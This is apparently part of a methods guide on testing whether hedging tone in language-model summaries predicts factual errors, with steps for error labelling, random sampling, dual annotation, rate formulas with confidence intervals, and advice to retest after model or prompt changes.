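A team that still wants to use tone can test it on its own summaries, which should come from the same model, prompt and type of document as those the team will review.

1. Define an error. The ten categories in *From Tokens to Semantics* are a useful starting point, with separate labels for added hedges and omissions. The team also has to decide whether true background information counts as an error if the source doesn't mention it.
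2. Choose whole summaries at random, including ones with no hedges. Labelling only suspicious sentences would make it impossible to know how many errors the others contain.
3. Have two people independently compare every sentence with the source. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, sets two independent experts as the minimum. Other people should label the tone, without seeing the error labels, because assertive wording can influence judgements of accuracy.
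4. Write down the tone rule before looking at the results. It might be a word list or a model prompt. Liu and Cohan published a prompt for extracting hedges, but it tells the model to skip phrases about historical records and other sources of information. A team that cares about lost attributions would have to change it.
5. Count the wrong and correct sentences that the rule flags ($a$ and $b$) and the wrong and correct ones it doesn't flag ($c$ and $d$). Then compute the rates below, with 95% confidence intervals.

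| Rate | Formula | In the 1,000-sentence example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences to check | $(a+b)/(a+b+c+d)$ | 10.5% |
| Share of errors caught | $a/(a+c)$ | 20% |
| Error rate in flagged sentences | $a/(a+b)$ | 9.5% |
| Error rate in the rest | $c/(c+d)$ | 4.5% |

The labelled sample has to be larger than many teams would expect, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many errors the sample contains. If 1,000 labelled sentences contain 50 errors and the signal flags 10 of them, the 95% interval for the share caught is about 11% to 33%. Checking the same number of sentences at random would catch 10.5% of the errors, so even this sample barely shows that the signal works. With 200 sentences and two of 10 errors flagged, the interval is 6% to 51%, which is almost useless. These intervals assume that sentences are independent, and they would be wider if errors clustered in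 a few bad summaries.

If the team tries several word lists or thresholds, it should choose one using part of the data and report its results on the rest. All sentences from the same document should stay in the same part, because Wang found that splitting questions about one document between training and test data could inflate AUROC by up to 0.03.

The team should discard the signal in any of these cases:

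- The share of errors caught is not clearly higher than the share of sentences checked.
- Nearly all sentences have the same tone score. Zhang and colleagues give similar advice about numerical confidence, which they would not use for fine distinctions when the scores cluster near the top.
- Another method, such as a source check, catches more errors in the same amount of time.
- The signal works for one type of document but fails or reverses for another, and the team can't treat them separately.

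Even if a signal passes these tests, the sentences it doesn't flag may still need checking. In the example, 4.5% of them are wrong, which may be acceptable in notes from an internal meeting but not in a list of a patient's medicines.

A new model is a reason to repeat the test, even if its summaries are better. *UR$^{2}$-MLLM* (2026) counted hedges in chest X-ray reports by radiologists and by models trained to write such reports. The radiologists' most common hedge was "likely", while every version of the model used "appears" most often. A rule that relied on "likely" could therefore give quite different results on the models' reports. Source checks need retesting too. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-5 as the summarizer of doctor–patient conversations, their system had to flag 62% of sentences instead of 14% to meet the same target.

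A prompt change can stop hedges from signaling errors without making the summaries worse. Suppose a new instruction to preserve the source's uncertainty raises the number of correct hedged sentences from 95 to 190, while 10 of the 50 wrong sentences still have a hedge. The summaries are now more faithful in tone, but a reviewer who checks all 200 hedged sentences will find 10 errors, as many as a random 200 would contain on average. The team should test again after any change to the model, the prompt, the language or the type of source. The team should also label a small random sample at regular intervals, since a provider may update a model without much notice.
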